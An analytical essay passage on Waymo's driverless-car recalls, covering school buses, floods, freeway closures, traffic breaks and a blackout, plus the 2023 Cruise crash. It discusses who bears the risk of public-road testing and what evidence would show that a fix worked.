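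Practice on phone packing had not reached that point. Going from 16 to 96 robots cut failures from 16 to 2 in 120 trials, an eightfold drop for six times as much data. But those robots repeated one task in a controlled setting, where there are far fewer ways to fail than on public roads. Even there, developers had fewer failures to learn from as the rate fell from about one in 8 attempts to one in 60. On the road, the share of exceptions that are the first of their kind gives developers some idea of how much remains to find.

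### Who bears the risk

Developers can learn from field exceptions only after they happen, and on public roads some happen to people who never agreed to take part in a test. A pedestrian cannot opt out of a company's test or share in its profits, but may be hurt by a mistake whose recording makes the next version safer for someone else.

Developers reply that they cannot learn enough in any other way. Waymo argues that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because supervised driving and simulation can mask situations that a driverless car has to handle alone. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that standards based on such experience would also favour Waymo, which has a large head start. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make the argument wrong, since shadow mode and replay cannot show how other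 people will react to decisions a car never carries out.

Even if public driving is necessary, who should pay for its mistakes remains an open question. It is reasonable to expect companies to use cheaper and safer sources of evidence first. A developer can reproduce floods or lowered ramps on a closed track, so learning about them on public roads is harder to justify than learning there about a combination of events nobody had imagined. Kalra and Paddock propose that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. This would move some of the cost away from the people who are hurt, though money cannot fully compensate for a serious injury.

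A company has a stronger reply once its fleet has a good record. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so stopping the fleet would put the public in more danger if people drove those miles instead. But no company could make this argument for the first driverless miles, and a company with a poor record or no published mileage cannot rely on Waymo's. The argument also applies only weakly to a new release, because nobody yet knows its crash rate. And a lower total does not remove the objection of someone whom a driverless car hit and a human driver would have missed.

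For chatbots, much of the risk falls on users. A programmer can usually reject a bad edit from Composer. But OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and someone in that state is poorly placed to recognise a harmful answer, complain about it or give meaningful consent to being part of the data. Clinicians can write difficult test conversations before release, as they did for OpenAI, to find failures before users experience them.

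## Whether the fixes held in driverless cars

Waymo's recalls show how exceptions on public roads led to repairs. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, list the events that led to that conclusion and describe the remedy. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually new software or a narrower operating domain. Waymo writes these reports itself and can list only the incidents it knows about. In its reports on school buses, floods and freeway closures, it left the field for the cause blank, although its descriptions of the defects partly explain what went wrong.

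### School buses

Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car when it was holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the feature caused no trouble at stopped school buses until the August 2025 release changed the software's predictions. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. The first known failure came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

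Waymo noticed that such events were becoming more common, and its engineers found the fault in October. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its flashing lights. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations, the last on 14 November, but to no collisions. It formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after updating them.

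The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

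Waymo started installing the fix on the day of the letter and took 12 days to finish, so some of the cars in the five later violations may still have had the old software. That makes the violations weaker evidence that the fix failed.

Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed.

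Waymo followed the fix with a data collection day in December, but its cars passed stopped buses in Austin again on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published preliminary findings on the 12 January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in daylight and clear weather. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

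The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car did stop and then acted on the agent's wrong answer. The preliminary findings do not explain the agent's mistake, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point that people often break this rule, though one stop cannot show how often.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). An inquiry is not a finding, and the total number of incidents is not public, according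 to the same post.

That most incidents happened after the fix is weak evidence by itself that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the following year had roughly 36 school weeks. Even if incidents per week had dropped by 70%, most would still have happened after the fix. But Waymo's statement suggests that the later incidents had ended by March. If so, they all fell within about 12 school weeks, and incidents per week must have stayed above three quarters of their earlier level, though a growing fleet could explain part of that.

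Citations also undercount violations. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car.

### Flooded roads

Waymo first responded to the flooding problem by narrowing its cars' operating domain instead of introducing new software. Its filing with NHTSA dates the restrictions to 20 April 2026, the day its car drove on into the water. The company's safety board decided on a recall four days later.

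The filing lists no earlier event, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. If the same fault was responsible, Waymo had about two weeks to restrict its cars before the second one entered high water.

A software fix lowers the chance of failure in a flood, which is *r*ₖ in the weighted sum of failure rates, while a restriction lowers *p*ₖ, the chance of meeting a flood. Restrictions can take effect within hours, but they work only if the company can predict where the water will be, and they don't make a car any better at handling a flood it meets unexpectedly. NHTSA (2026) therefore treated the recall as incomplete and told Waymo to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report.

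A storm tested the restrictions on 18 November. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its San Francisco fleet in advance, then paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still had problems. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. One car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. The Machine Record lists a second car as disabled at another junction.

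The Oak Street car stopped for the water, which the car in April had not done. Stopping was safer for the car, though it made the traffic worse. This is not clear evidence that the fault was fixed, because the April fault affected faster roads and the software may always have stopped for water on slower ones. The second car's breakdown would be more worrying if the car had driven into deep water, but the register does not give the cause.

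Five days later, Waymo paused the Bay Area service again, this time before the rain arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Closing a whole region restricts the cars more reliably than having them avoid individual roads, but passengers then have to travel some other way, and the cars gain no experience in the conditions they handle badly.

### Closed freeway lanes

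On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past the signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more entries followed on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that its safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

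The April measures had followed a failure to recognise ramp signs, but the May entries may also have involved wrong priorities. The June software addressed both faults and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

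Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company's next recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury.

The known incidents were about as frequent after the June remedy as before it. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, so the 13 entries in April and May came from about six months of service, or roughly two a month. The 11 incidents in the autumn came from about four and a half months, also roughly two a month. The comparison is crude because Waymo's filing mentions "other events" besides the 13, and the rate per mile could have fallen if the cars drove many more freeway miles after June. Even so, the counts show no sign of a large improvement.

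The 24 incidents also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 15 of them happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so after one car enters, those behind it are likely to follow. A company can redirect the others if it detects the first entry quickly, but on 9 November three cars entered the same construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

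Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Burlingame entries had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo also left freeways in its other markets, saying it did so to evaluate its performance.

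On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a remedy, so its first response was again to narrow the operating domain.

### Police who direct traffic

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280, in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that Californian police call this a traffic break. One or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to keep drivers back while someone clears debris or a crash ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

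Waymo's June software had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, the improvement applies only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway doesn't meet that condition. This shows how a fix can be too specific to help with a closely related problem, though the limit may not explain the incident, because the software presumably had other rules for emergency vehicles.

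A second recall filed on 19 November concerned junctions where a person controls the traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there and wait. Waymo finished updating the cars less than two weeks before it filed the recall, on 6 November, which is too short a time to judge the fix.

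Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of a similar collision in Austin in May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, moved forward once the cross traffic had cleared, and was in a low-speed collision with another car. Nobody reported an injury. This may not be the crash that led to the recall.

### The San Francisco blackout

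In the power cut of December 2025, many cars failed at the same time even though each was following a procedure that had worked before. This can happen when cars send requests faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If an outage raises that to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take another 30 minutes to reach the front. Doubling the staff would remove the delay in this example, but making cars better at recognizing unlit traffic lights would not help if each car still had to send a request.

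Waymo responded by giving its cars specific information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the number of requests, but small outages can't properly test the change because the old procedure handled those too.

Remote staff played a part in both incidents, answering too slowly during the San Francisco blackout and incorrectly in the January school bus case in Austin. Relying on people to settle unusual cases does not remove the risk, because it adds a second system that can fail. A large outage may also produce several kinds of unusual situation at once. Police often direct traffic by hand when signals are out, so a car that handles unlit signals well can still have trouble following an officer's directions.

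### The Cruise crash of 2023

Waymo has the longest record, but Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the most serious failure of this kind. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

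Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. California was stricter with Cruise than it later was with Waymo. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is no long driverless record to judge the fix by.

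The crash is a good example of a tail event. Each part was foreseeable, but a test that included pedestrians, nearby crashes and pulling over could still have left out the combination.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A change in software, which led to a wrong priority | Waymo's filing |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A wrong answer from remote staff | Preliminary NTSB findings |
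| Flooded road, April 2026 | A wrong priority after correct detection | Waymo's filing, which does not explain the decision |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Failure to recognise closure signs | Waymo's filing |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | A wrong priority, failure of recognition, or both | Waymo's filing |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Unknown | Waymo was still developing a remedy |
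| Traffic break, November 2026 | Probably unfamiliar input | The car's behaviour |
| Officer hidden from view | Probably unfamiliar input | Waymo's description of the crash |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Overload of a shared process | Waymo's account |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Unfamiliar input, which led to the wrong response | Cruise's recall |

Unfamiliar input is a plausible main cause in only three of the ten cases in the table. Two of the three are Waymo's, and Waymo has not confirmed that explanation in either. These cases can't show what share of all failures unfamiliar input causes, because recalls overrepresent mistakes that recur or attract attention. A mistake that happens once in a strange situation may never lead to a recall. The table does show that several of the best-documented failures involved other problems.

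The categories also overlap. The school bus fault arose only from the combination of the new predictions and an existing rule about making way for buses. Engineers could have fixed it by reversing the prediction change, but Waymo changed the priority instead, which should also protect against other prediction errors that make a car seem to be blocking a bus.

Driving into the flood could also have been an error of judgement about uncertain evidence. The car had detected water that was only "potentially" too deep, and stopping for a shallow puddle on a 40 mph road could cause a rear-end collision. If the software couldn't reliably determine the depth, better measurement would help as much as a stricter rule. Waymo's filing doesn't give the software's level of confidence.

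Construction zones are the hardest to classify. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) argues that they are "a daily feature of American freeways" and that the service was not ready. That is a strong objection to calling them rare events, but a particular arrangement of cones, signs and lanes can still be rare. Neither the filings nor the news reports give the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. Expanding onto freeways also changed the distribution, because it exposed the cars to closures that don't occur on city streets.

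In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and the NTSB is also investigating. Until they report their findings, the crash is not evidence for any of these causes.

### The argument over quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman says that problems with floods, school buses and freeway closures all followed the same pattern: Waymo made a quick fix, kept driving, had further incidents and eventually issued a recall. He argues that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because no company can track every hazard in real time, and asks why anyone should trust the next quick fix. He also suggests that Waymo acted only after prominent news stories, but acknowledges that correlation is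 not causation.

The freeway record supports much of this criticism. Waymo let its cars back onto freeways after the April measures, and seven of them entered closed lanes in May. The autumn incidents happened after Koopman's article and after a full software remedy, so a slower and more thorough repair did not solve the problem either. The criticism applies less well to the floods, because Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the 20 April event and decided on a recall that week, although it is unclear why it hadn't acted after the 4 April incident.

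Waymo's November fix did not stop its cars from passing the district's school buses, which is what the district wanted. Waymo may still have removed the fault it identified in August's software, since the one later case with published findings had a different cause. A company that counts only repeats of a known fault can report success while the same dangerous behaviour continues for other reasons.

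Waymo defends its cars mainly by pointing to outcomes. It reports no collisions from the school bus fault or the freeway closures, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A reader who replied to Koopman made the argument more generally, asking whether it is worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. The reader added that most human drivers break traffic rules every day.

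That choice is often easier than it seems, because a company can get the wider benefit without accepting the rare failures. Waymo could have kept most of its Austin service and paused it while school buses were running. Or, as Koopman suggests, it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. These measures have drawbacks, including more trips by human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. But the children at the bus stop had no say in the risk, and the measures would have lasted only until Waymo had evidence that the fix worked.

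California now requires such evidence before Waymo can return to freeways. The company must show the DMV that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 10,000 closed lanes would take 30,000 independent closures without a mistake. Sending 30 cars past each of 1,000 closures would not be enough, because the trials would not be independent. While the driverless cars are off the freeway, the closures would have to come from simulation, test tracks, recordings or cars with a person ready to take over.
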